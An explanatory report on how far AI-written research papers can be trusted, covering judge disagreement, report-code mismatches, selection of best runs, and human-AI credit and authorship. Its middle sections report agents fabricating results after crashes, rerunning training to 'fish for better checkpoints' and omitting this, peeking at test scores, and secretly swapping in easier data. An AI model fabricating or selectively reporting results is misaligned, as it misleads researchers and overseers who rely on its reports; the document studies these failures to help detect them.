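GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best score, which is a reason for suspicion. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's assessments with those of the scientists, who each read three AI-written papers on their own topic. The judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 points they raised about whether the papers had achieved the goal. But nobody asked the scientists to compare the papers with the files, so this agreement doesn't validate the judge's integrity verdicts.

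Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the benchmark's prompt, criteria and grading code. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) last, so OpenAI's lead doesn't seem to come from GPT-6 Astra favouring OpenAI's agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

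The effect on the headline rate can be estimated roughly. The second judge accepted 7 of the 24 papers that the first had failed, and 5 of the 6 that it had passed. If those proportions held for the whole benchmark, the number of passes would be

114 × 7/24 + 21 × 5/6 ≈ 51,

or 38% of the papers instead of 16%. This is a crude estimate from 30 papers, most of which the second judge graded only once. It still suggests that a statement like "84% of AI-written papers fail an integrity check" is incomplete without the name of the judge. Each judge was quite consistent with itself, so repeating the grading wouldn't have revealed the problem. Nobody has gone through the disagreements to decide which judge was right, and until someone does, the range is more informative than either figure. On either figure, most of the papers fail.

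### When the numbers reproduce but the method doesn't match

A different approach is to rerun the code. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 188 repositories released by AutoSOTA, each with a report and code. AutoSOTA is an automated system that tries to improve on the best existing machine-learning models. Almost half of the repositories were impossible to audit, mostly because data or trained models were missing. For the other 96, Claude models suggested possible discrepancies and three of the researchers checked them by hand.

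They found at least one discrepancy between report and code in 28 of the 96 repositories (29%). The most common was a method that differed substantially from its description, followed by leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training process. Only one repository had results typed directly into the code, and none had a made-up dataset.

Rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores in 33 repositories, but in eight of those the code contradicted the report. One report in the collection credited a particular way of adding information to the model with reducing error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. Someone who reran such code and got the reported score would naturally take the report as confirmed.

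The remaining 25 repositories, about a quarter, passed both tests. Many runs failed for practical reasons, so the other three quarters can't all be counted as false. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but the auditors could get only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so they couldn't run the full method and rightly left open whether the reported score was correct.

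The 29% is much lower than the 67% in *Into the Unknown*, where the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of 135 papers. The studies differ in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to better agents. AutoSOTA's reports describe changes to existing code, whereas the agents in *Into the Unknown* wrote whole papers on open problems under detailed rules, and longer descriptions have more room for error. The auditors also used different standards. Shen and colleagues could only study repositories that were complete enough to audit, and these may be the more careful ones.

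### Right result, wrong explanation

A paper's explanation of a result can be wrong even when every number matches its source and the code matches its description. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in a simulated particle detector buried in ice. When a muon or an electron passes by, it gives off light, and the detector records when each photon arrives. An AI agent had to determine whether the two particles can be told apart by their photons' arrival times. They can, and one good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first.

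In four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent reached a result that held up on its own data but defended it with physics that the same data contradicted. The same happened in three of eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. In one case, the prompt contained a false claim that electrons produce the larger share of early light. The agent tested this, found the opposite and said so. It then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and justified this by saying that a muon's light is naturally spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than for electrons.

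In three other runs, the agent measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration, and concluded that electrons give the sharper first flash. At 10 metres this share did separate the particles, but this was because electrons produced many more photons, and a few late ones lengthened the event so that most of the light fell into its first part. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data gave an early share of 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

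All five agents given the correct measure in the prompt applied it properly, and all five given the false claim rejected it. So these models could test a claim in the prompt against data, but didn't reliably test their own explanations the same way. When the prompt required the agent to ask what could be wrong with its conclusions, among other steps, five Claude runs had no such errors, but both Gemini runs did.

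Eulig proposes turning the agent's explanation into a prediction and testing it under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it. This test caught four of the seven cases. He found the other three only by calculating the correct measure, which a researcher with a new problem wouldn't have. He devised both checks after classifying the runs, so their success on these seven cases is weak evidence that they would work on new ones. He alone classified the runs, which all came from one simulation. He claims that such errors occur but makes no claim about how often, and the four in 20 shouldn't be quoted as a rate.

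### Do newer models do better?

Two earlier studies found more outright invention. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the widely repeated figure that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 tasks, but the 80% refers to eight of the ten tasks on which Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ran the experiments. An LLM judge flagged results that rested on synthetic or placeholder data. Typically, the real experiment had crashed and the agent had generated plausible results instead, even when instructed not to.

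In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested an early version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o. Five of its twelve experiments failed to run. It wrote seven papers about the others, four of which contained incorrect or invented numbers. One experiment was meant to compare four values of a setting, but the system used only the first value throughout. Beel and colleagues used only one dataset and one code template, so their results illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

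Only two of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* had results typed into the code. This suggests that the crudest fabrications have become rarer, but the tasks and judges were too different for a proper comparison.

Comparisons within that benchmark are better evidence. OpenAI's newer agent passed 97.8% of the integrity criteria, up from 88.7% for its older one. For Anthropic, the figures were 65.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 59.5% for Opus 5 and 90.4% for Opus 5.5. So a new release can be much better than the last, but not every release is an improvement. Some of the gaps between developers may come from the harnesses, since the program that checked whether an agent had finished broke down more often for some Claude agents than for others.

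It is also unclear whether Opus 5.5's improvement extends beyond the few numbers the judge checked, since the judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on every decimal number it could handle, it traced 76% to a source for GPT-6 Astra but only 14% for Opus 5.5, about the same as for the agents that never passed. These percentages aren't error rates, because the checker misses many numbers that do have a source, and it covered only four of Astra's papers. They may mean that Opus 5.5 reports its main results correctly and is careless with the rest, but the team treats this as a hypothesis.

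### Supervised agents and human authors

In all of these tests, agents worked without the guidance a researcher would normally give. A supervisor might have asked why one of the two settings was missing and prevented a false claim. On the other hand, the agents in *Into the Unknown* knew the rules for honest reporting in advance, unlike many agents in ordinary use. Supervision also helps only if the supervisor opens the files, because someone who reads just the finished paper can't tell that a fidelity of 0.9992 belongs to the baseline. None of these studies measured how much supervision reduces the errors, so their rates apply to unsupervised agents.

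None of them has a human baseline either, and people misreport their work too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that a program called statcheck recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. A rule that fails a paper for a single error would therefore fail roughly half of them on this check alone. But this rate can't be compared with the 84%, because statcheck only tests whether the numbers within a paper agree with each other, not whether they came from the experiment the paper describes.

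Nobody yet knows how human researchers would do on the same test. A fair comparison would give them the same fifteen problems, keep all their files, and have the same judges grade their papers without knowing who wrote them. If they also failed most of the time, the criteria would be stricter than normal scientific practice. If they mostly passed, that would be a reason to trust the agents' papers less than human ones.

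## What do these accounts leave out about failed attempts?

The judge in *Into the Unknown* mostly caught papers whose text disagreed with their files. If an agent trains a model twenty times and reports only the best score, the text and the files agree. Readers will still think the method is better than it is, even if every sentence in the paper is true.

### What luck produces in twenty attempts

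In the invented picture-classifier run, eight comparisons carried a risk of about one in three that at least one would succeed by luck. With 20 independent tests of a false hypothesis at the same 5% level, the risk rises to

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Tests on the same data usually overlap, so the real risk of a false positive is somewhat lower. A reader who knows about all 20 tests can correct for them by requiring a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, from each one, which keeps the overall risk just under 5%. Readers can't make that correction for tests the paper doesn't mention.

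Luck also inflates scores, as it did for the best of the 40 penalty settings. Under the same assumptions (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points), the best of 20 runs of a single method is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which makes

1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.93 points.

So a method that is no better than the baseline will seem to beat it by almost a point if the agent compares its own best run with the baseline's average. Even the best of five runs is 0.58 points above the average.

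The expected advantage from luck also depends on how the agent picks the winner. Suppose each of the 20 runs covers four datasets, with independent luck on each. If the agent picks the run with the best average over the four, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the advantage is about 0.47 points. If it picks the best run separately for each dataset, the advantage is the full 0.93 points.

### Reruns in InnovationEval

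In InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, agents did this even though their transcripts show that they knew its effect. The agents had to invent a better way to train a language model further after its initial training. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that human researchers had recently published and that the tested models had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access.

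Both agents struggled and began to repeat almost identical training runs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents then submitted their best result for each dataset, following the more flattering of the two rules above. Both transcripts show that the agents recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved state of the model in training. It mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and only for some metrics. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up.

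Little of the claimed improvement was confirmed. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% when Owen and Bye counted just the gains within the scope of the task and compared the methods at similar training times. Sol's method was much slower than SDPO, so part of the drop from 35% to 15% corrects for speed, not selection.

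Owen and Bye write that the two write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Both explained their mechanisms in detail but left out that they did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score with a method derived from a partial version of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO either, although it had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and had searched the starting code for that name.

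Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They leave open how far the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. The inflated score is worthless in each case, but the answer affects whether to believe the agents' other claims.

### When the system picks the winner

Selection can also be built into a system, so that the model writing the paper never makes the choice. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) covers the open-ended version of The AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. Both use a language model to choose which experiments to carry forward. Machine-learning researchers normally use one set of data, the validation set, to choose between candidates, and another, the test set, for a single measurement at the end. If a test score helps to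 choose the winner, it is no longer a fair estimate of how good the winner is.

In both systems, the model that chose among candidates could see their test scores. To find out whether it used them, Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects with five candidates each, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A model that didn't use the test scores would have chosen as before. The AI Scientist had picked the top candidate in 82% of 200 trials and the bottom one in none. After the reversal, it picked the top candidate, still ranked by training and validation scores, in 31.5% and the bottom one in 49%. Agent Laboratory changed less, from 78.5% to 43.5% for the top candidate and from 1% to 10% for the bottom one.

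The model had no obvious reason to ignore a score it was given, so the better solution is to hide the test scores until the choice is final. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly revise a policy for acting in an interactive environment, uses 16 hidden cases to select each agent's best version and 32 others to calculate the reported score.

A system can also make its result look better by choosing easy datasets before it runs any experiments. When Luo and colleagues asked The AI Scientist to choose four of 20 datasets, 18% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the prompt also gave the best previous score on each dataset, which revealed how hard the dataset was, the share rose to 47%. A complete list of experiments wouldn't show this, because it would leave out the datasets the system didn't choose. Agent Laboratory, however, mostly took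 the first four datasets on the list, and neither system seemed to choose its performance measures to get a better score.

Some papers also left out that the system had changed the data. Luo and colleagues had given a random 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively, on the full test set. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In those runs and two others, it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and it sometimes didn't disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose it either time. Luo and colleagues noticed because they knew the highest score to expect, but readers of an ordinary paper don't have that information.

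They also measured how much an auditor gains from seeing the logs and code as well as the paper. For each of four faults (a poor choice of datasets, leaked test data, misused measures and selection after the results), they collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and asked a language model to identify which ones. With the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For selection after the results, the share of affected projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%, while it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean projects either way.

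That is a large improvement, but the test is not yet usable. If one paper in ten had selected its results in this way, an auditor with the logs would correctly flag about 7 of every 100 papers and wrongly flag about 24. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and Luo and colleagues had planted some of the faults themselves, so today's models may do better on real cases. Long logs are still difficult for newer models. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that their best score for locating cheating on Meta's HackBench was 65 out of 100.

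### Post hoc choices without hidden experiments

Agents don't always hide their failures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was designed for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The reviewers gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

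David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its methods bizarre and its results "clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the outcome. He objected, for example, that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the five main personality traits it studied. But Kirgis and colleagues went through the model's raw outputs and all the code and found no experiments that the agent had hidden or misrepresented. Both agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. This surprised the team, because seven of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about it beforehand expected the agent to cherry-pick.

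The two findings are compatible, because an agent can keep every experiment in the repository and still choose its traits after an early result. The resulting paper may prove little, since the choice was fitted to the outcome. Africa also complained that the heavily hedged prose often made it hard to tell what the agent had done, so disclosure somewhere in the files is of limited use to a reader.

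The other paper, by contrast, concluded too much from its failures. The agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial tests. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". If a small test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that relies on it will reject a good idea seven times out of ten. Readers can therefore learn little from a list of failed attempts unless the account also describes how thorough each one was.

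GPT-5.6 Sol, which left out its reruns in InnovationEval, also repeated the second of these projects. This time it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. One run in each setting is weak evidence, and the harnesses may have differed. But the task in InnovationEval was to get a higher score, which reruns can produce, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy reviewers. This difference may explain the change in behaviour better than any fixed tendency of the model to be honest or dishonest.

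### Selection by people

An agent's transcript contains a record of any experiments it reran, but if people start ten agents and publish the work of one, neither that agent nor its transcript has any record of the other nine.

When people choose which agents' results to publish, they add to the bias from agents choosing their best runs. Suppose each of ten agents trains the same useless method 20 times and honestly reports that its score is the best of 20. A careful reader subtracts 0.93 points, the average gap between the best of 20 and the mean. But if the developer publishes only the highest of the ten scores, that score is the best of 200, which is on average 1.37 points above the mean. After the reader's correction, the method still seems 0.44 points better than it is.

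Peer review allows the same kind of selection. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, ten submissions give a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. Chance plays a large part in these decisions. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

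Publishing only the successes is fine if readers know the total. OpenAI's October mathematics release had 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, so readers can at least estimate a success rate.

### What an honest account would report

To correct for selection, a reader needs to know how many attempts there were, when they stopped, how the published one was chosen and how much computing the whole project used. The table gives an example of this information for an invented project in which one training run takes 30 GPU-hours.

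| Figure | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts made | 20 runs on each of four datasets, 80 in all | Work out how much luck could have added |
| Stopping rule | The plan set the number at 20 in advance | Rule out that the agent stopped at the first good result |
| Selection rule | Highest score for each dataset | Subtract about 0.93 points from each score |
| Compute used | 3,000 GPU-hours, including abandoned work | Compare with the 80 × 30 = 2,400 hours that the runs explain |

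The stopping rule is easy to forget, but it matters because an agent that keeps testing a false hypothesis until it gets a significant result will eventually get one, after 20 independent tests on average at the 5% threshold. Compute is a useful check on the reported number of attempts because it is harder to redefine. In the example, 600 hours of compute are unaccounted for, enough for 20 more runs, so a reader has reason to ask whether they went to harmless debugging or to unreported attempts.

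An agent could also report fewer attempts than it made by deciding that some runs don't count, for example by leaving out a bad result and saying that the run crashed. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes a plan for agent-run experiments that guards against this. The plan keeps runs whose training diverged or gave meaningless numbers, and it forbids dropping failed random seeds. It also distinguishes running out of budget from execution failures.

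These figures cover only what the developer knows and is willing to reveal. People should report how many runs, papers and prompts they discarded, since the model can't.

### Registering the plan in advance

Researchers can prevent much of this by writing down the hypothesis, the number of runs and the measure of success before they see any results. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) describes a similar practice in particle physics, where researchers usually develop an analysis on simulated data, test whether it finds planted signals, and apply it to the real data only once the method is fixed. If the plan in InnovationEval had been to run each dataset three times and report the average, the agents would have gained nothing from the reruns, or the reruns would at least have been visible as a departure from the plan.

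A harness can enforce such a plan by storing it where the agent can't edit it and holding back the test data. Asking the agent to follow its plan is not enough. The agent on the personas project planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but after a promising early result from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents followed even explicit instructions less closely as a run went on. Someone therefore has to compare the plan with the log. The register also has to be outside the developer's control, or a developer could register ten projects and publish only one.

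Registering a plan in advance doesn't make the test a good one. The AI Scientist picked its easy datasets while planning, so registration would have recorded the bias without preventing it.

Exploratory work is harder to register because nobody knows at the start what will need testing. An agent looking for a new training method has to try things and change course, so a rule can't limit it to its first idea. A sensible compromise is to let the agent explore freely, then freeze the best candidate and test it again from scratch. *The Agentic Scientist* does this by retraining the frozen candidate, without anything saved from the search, in environments kept sealed until then.

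In the example of the 20 runs, five fresh runs, a quarter as many as the search used, would be enough to expose the false gain. Their average would vary around the true improvement of zero with a standard deviation of 0.5/√5 ≈ 0.22 points, so an apparent gain of 0.93 would almost certainly disappear. The agent must report the fresh result whatever it is, because repeating the confirmation until it succeeds would bring the problem back.

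A successful confirmation shows that a result is real, but not how often the system finds real results, so a developer who claims that an agent can do research still has to report its failed projects. In some fields, there is also no fresh data for confirmation, as with a single historical archive or a rare astronomical event. Readers then have to judge the reported analysis mainly by how many analyses the agent tried.

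## How is credit divided between people and AI?

People who choose which results to publish do part of the work of discovery. The other parts are choosing the problem, supplying the key idea, carrying out the work, checking it and writing it up. In most recent cases, people and AI systems have shared these six parts, and a phrase like "with the help of AI" doesn't show who did which.

It is especially easy to lose track of whether AI supplied the key idea or carried out the work, because a statement like "We used AI to write the proofs" could be true in either case. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes one paper for which the researchers already knew the outline of the proofs and AI filled in the missing details. It also describes more recent papers in which AI contributed ideas that were crucial to the results.

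### Three meanings of credit

Giving someone credit for a result can mean that they caused it, that it would not have happened without them, or that they answer for it if it is wrong. In a hypothetical project, these are not all true of the same person or AI.

Ana, an ecologist, has counted the frogs in a wetland every spring for twenty years. In some years most of them die, and nobody knows why. She gives her unpublished counts to an AI agent and asks for an explanation. The agent suggests that warm days in February wake the frogs and a late frost then kills them. It finds the weather records, runs the analysis and drafts a paper. Ruth, who heads the laboratory, checks every step and signs as the responsible author. Meanwhile, a biologist at another university has had the same idea about frost and has arranged to test it on Ana's counts in the summer.

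The agent caused the discovery in the ordinary sense, since it had the idea and did the analysis. But the discovery hardly depended on the agent, because the other biologist would have made it a few months later. If credit goes to whoever the discovery depended on most, Ana deserves the most, because nobody could have tested the idea without her counts, although she didn't think of the explanation. Ruth is responsible for the analysis, so the journal will write to her if it turns out to contain an error.

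The second kind of credit gives odd results when several candidates could have done the job. The agent and the other biologist were both ready, so neither was necessary, but the agent still did the work. A journal that wants a correction needs to know who is responsible for the paper. A funder deciding whether to pay for more computing or for more people to count frogs should care most about what would have happened otherwise, which contribution statements almost never address.

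### Role lists and authorship rules

Many journals ask authors to describe their contributions using CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. It has 14 roles: conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. Authors can also say whether a contribution was leading, equal or supporting.

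CRediT's roles are a poor fit for the contributions people argue about most in AI work. "Conceptualization" covers both setting the aim and having the ideas, so Ana and the agent would get the same label for doing very different things. No role covers writing the prompt or picking the best of a model's outputs.

Authorship rules depend on accountability. *Nature* and *Science* announced in January 2023 that they would not accept a language model as an author, after several papers listed ChatGPT as one. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many medical journals follow, added the same ban that year. It sets four conditions for authorship: contributing substantially to the design or the data, helping to draft or revise the text, approving the final version, and agreeing to take responsibility for the whole work. A chatbot can't meet the last condition,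 however much of the research it did. The human authors must disclose its use.

This rule works well as long as some person did enough to qualify as an author. If an AI system has the idea, does the work and writes the text, the person who started it may be willing to answer for the paper but may not have contributed enough to count as its author, which would leave the paper without a proper author.

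OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken opposite approaches to authorship. In August 2026, OpenAI argued that naming a person as the author of a proof produced entirely by an AI system would misrepresent what the system did and what human intellectual work is. Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes several papers that rely on an AI agent but list only human authors, even where the agent's contribution would have earned a person co-authorship. The reason given is that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, which no proof checker can guarantee.

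Both companies say that AI produced important mathematics and that people are responsible for the papers. They disagree about whether the author line should show what produced the mathematics or who is responsible for the paper.

Agents4Science 2025, the conference that accepted one of Trehan and Chopra's AI-written papers, reversed the usual rule and required an AI system as first author. The human authors also filled in a checklist on AI involvement in developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. They rated each stage as at least 95% human, mostly human, mostly AI, or more than 95% AI, and described the limitations they had noticed in the AI.

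The checklist is quick to complete and separates stages that a single label would merge, but it is unclear what its percentages measure. Measured in hours, people did nearly all of the experimental stage of the frog project, because Ana spent twenty springs in a wetland and the agent ran for an afternoon. The checklist also has no line for who chose the problem or selected the outputs. Even its top grade allows people to prompt the system and give it high-level guidance, so an author could choose that grade for work that a person steered several times.

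### Levels and cards for an AI mathematician

Feng and colleagues proposed a finer system along with their agent, Aletheia. Aletheia has one component that generates a solution, another that looks for flaws in it and a third that revises it, and they repeat this until the checker approves the solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. The team grades each result for autonomy and mathematical significance separately, because a trivial result can be fully autonomous. These are the autonomy levels:

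| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| H | Primarily Human (secondary AI input) | "Core mathematical content is human-generated"; AI contributes at most minor or auxiliary work, such as literature search, basic calculations or routine proofs the human author could have supplied |
| C | Human-AI Collaboration | A substantive collaboration in which "both parties contribute in an essential way" |
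| A | Essentially Autonomous | AI generates all of the core mathematical content "without any essential human intervention"; people still answer for the final paper |

The scale for significance runs from 0 (Negligible Novelty) through 1 (Minor Novelty), 2 (Publication Grade) and 3 (Major Advance) to 4 (Landmark Breakthrough). Level 3 is for results that meet the standard of the top five general mathematics journals. The team placed none of its own results above Level 2, which it defined broadly enough to include most papers by professional mathematicians.

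One paper, which calculates constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights, received an A2 rating. People posed the questions and worked on the exposition. Aletheia found the method, which came from a branch of mathematics unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the problem.

Level H mixes two meanings of credit, because it depends both on who produced the content and on whether people could have produced it themselves. For example, a paper on the running time of certain algorithms was graded H2. A number theorist had proved the bound the authors needed, and some of his colleagues found other ways to prove it. Aletheia then found a significantly better bound, which the authors published. The grade is reasonable for the paper as a whole, since the weaker bound was enough for its main purpose, but it is less convincing for the better bound, which nobody had reached without AI.

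Feng and colleagues would also grade a result H if a conversation with an AI system led a mathematician to the key idea but the system made no mathematical contribution of its own. They would do so even if the research might never have happened without that conversation, so a result graded H may still have depended on AI.

The team collected some evidence on what would have happened without Aletheia. It gave the same prompts to Gemini Deep Think, an AI system built on the same underlying model. Deep Think failed on all three prompts behind the eigenweights paper, but it solved eight of the 13 problems posed by Paul Erdős that Aletheia had answered, using about twice as much computing per problem. These results are useful for comparing AI systems, but they don't show what a mathematician would have achieved in the same weeks.

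The levels also don't account for selection. Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems are Level A because people corrected only minor inaccuracies in them. But the team started with 700 problems, for which Aletheia offered 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct, but 50 of those answered a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. Most of the remaining 13 were already in the literature. The proofs may well be Aletheia's own work, but people had to identify the few valuable ones.

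The team documents who did what in a human-AI interaction card, which lists the main exchanges in order. The card below is for a paper on independent sets, which are sets of points in a network where no two points are neighbours. Physicists use these sets to model gas molecules that repel each other. The paper's grade is C2.

| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Human | Asked for an inequality about independent sets |
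| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gave a fully correct solution |
| Human | Asked for a challenging extension of the result |
| Aletheia | Gave a proof outline with the crucial ideas, including "dual sets" and several key lemmas |
| Human | Worked out the details and devised new, simpler proofs |

The card is much more informative than "C2" because it shows that the AI supplied the strategy and people did the detailed work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. It also links to the raw prompts and outputs, and the team suggests publishing at least the most important of these for Level C and A papers.

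The card still leaves out the other models that received the prompt for the extension. According to a footnote elsewhere in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the mathematicians found only Aletheia's answer useful. The card also names Gemini 3 Deep Think for the first step, while the main text names Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The slip is small, but it is a reason to publish the raw material with the card.

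Other scales use the same words differently. The highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, is "AI as Research Associate". At this level, the agent runs one experiment after another without waiting for a person, but the researcher periodically inspects its report, adjusts the priorities and refines the plan. If those corrections were essential to the result, the same project would count as a collaboration on Feng and colleagues' scale.

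### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contained 372 groups of results from the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. They judge at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. As recently as February, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to their Level 3.

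OpenAI also made a strong claim of autonomy with the release, saying that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). In Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), this became "almost all" of the results.

If the model was given only a single prompt, no mathematician coached it through the proof. But the prompt may have contained a good hint, or the model may have made several attempts with the same prompt. Knowing that there was a single prompt also reveals little about what the model did next. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that readers couldn't tell whether the model had written each proof in one go and then checked it in Lean, or had gone back and forth many times, and either could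 follow from a single prompt.

The published computing figures fit the claim. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company put the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues note that this is far too little for the 10,000 agents OpenAI had used on an earlier problem. But both the claim and the figure come from OpenAI, and the average covers results, not failures. If the failed attempts took about as long as the successful ones, the computing for each published result was

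4,000 × 3 ÷ 372 ≈ 32 hours.

Readers need the prompts to check the claim directly. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. They object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because the summaries are compressed versions of what the model wrote. For the other 362 results, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account.

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had published recommendations for how it should be done. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board and they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to set up an independent group instead. The members are unpaid. Hairer (2026), a member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they signed nothing limiting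 what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. OpenAI followed part of it:

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompts for every result | Prompts for ten results |
| Publish the chain of thought for every result, at least in summary | Summaries for the same ten |
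| State the time taken and the estimated cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours on average |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose the problems | Statistics on the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42%, with more to follow |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | A GitHub repository run by OpenAI, which is exploring alternatives |
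| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Declined |

Giving the number of attempts is an improvement on August, but the number is much more informative with an explanation of how the lab chose the problems, which AGMAI also recommends. Leech and colleagues contrast the 372 successes in about 4,000 attempts, roughly 9%, with the 45% rate OpenAI had announced earlier. A reader can't interpret that difference without knowing how hard the two sets of problems were.

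The 42% figure makes the Lean proofs look more conclusive than they are, because four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

OpenAI defended its use of a closed model by saying that it is important to evaluate internal models on mathematics and other sciences "so we can accelerate developing the tools" for those fields. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had said that the pace of progress surprised the company's mathematicians and started a discussion about how to inform the field. The company promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

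AGMAI's objection concerns responsibility as well as access to the model. Traditionally, mathematicians who publish a paper are expected to understand its argument, to have checked it and to take full responsibility for it. They also give talks and answer questions. Nobody can do this for a proof that nobody yet understands. AGMAI therefore wants the lab to take responsibility for making sure that people come to understand the proof, and to help pay for that work.

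OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes about the major results. AGMAI wants established nonprofit institutions to decide which efforts get this kind of funding, since otherwise the company that produced the theorems would also choose who explains them.

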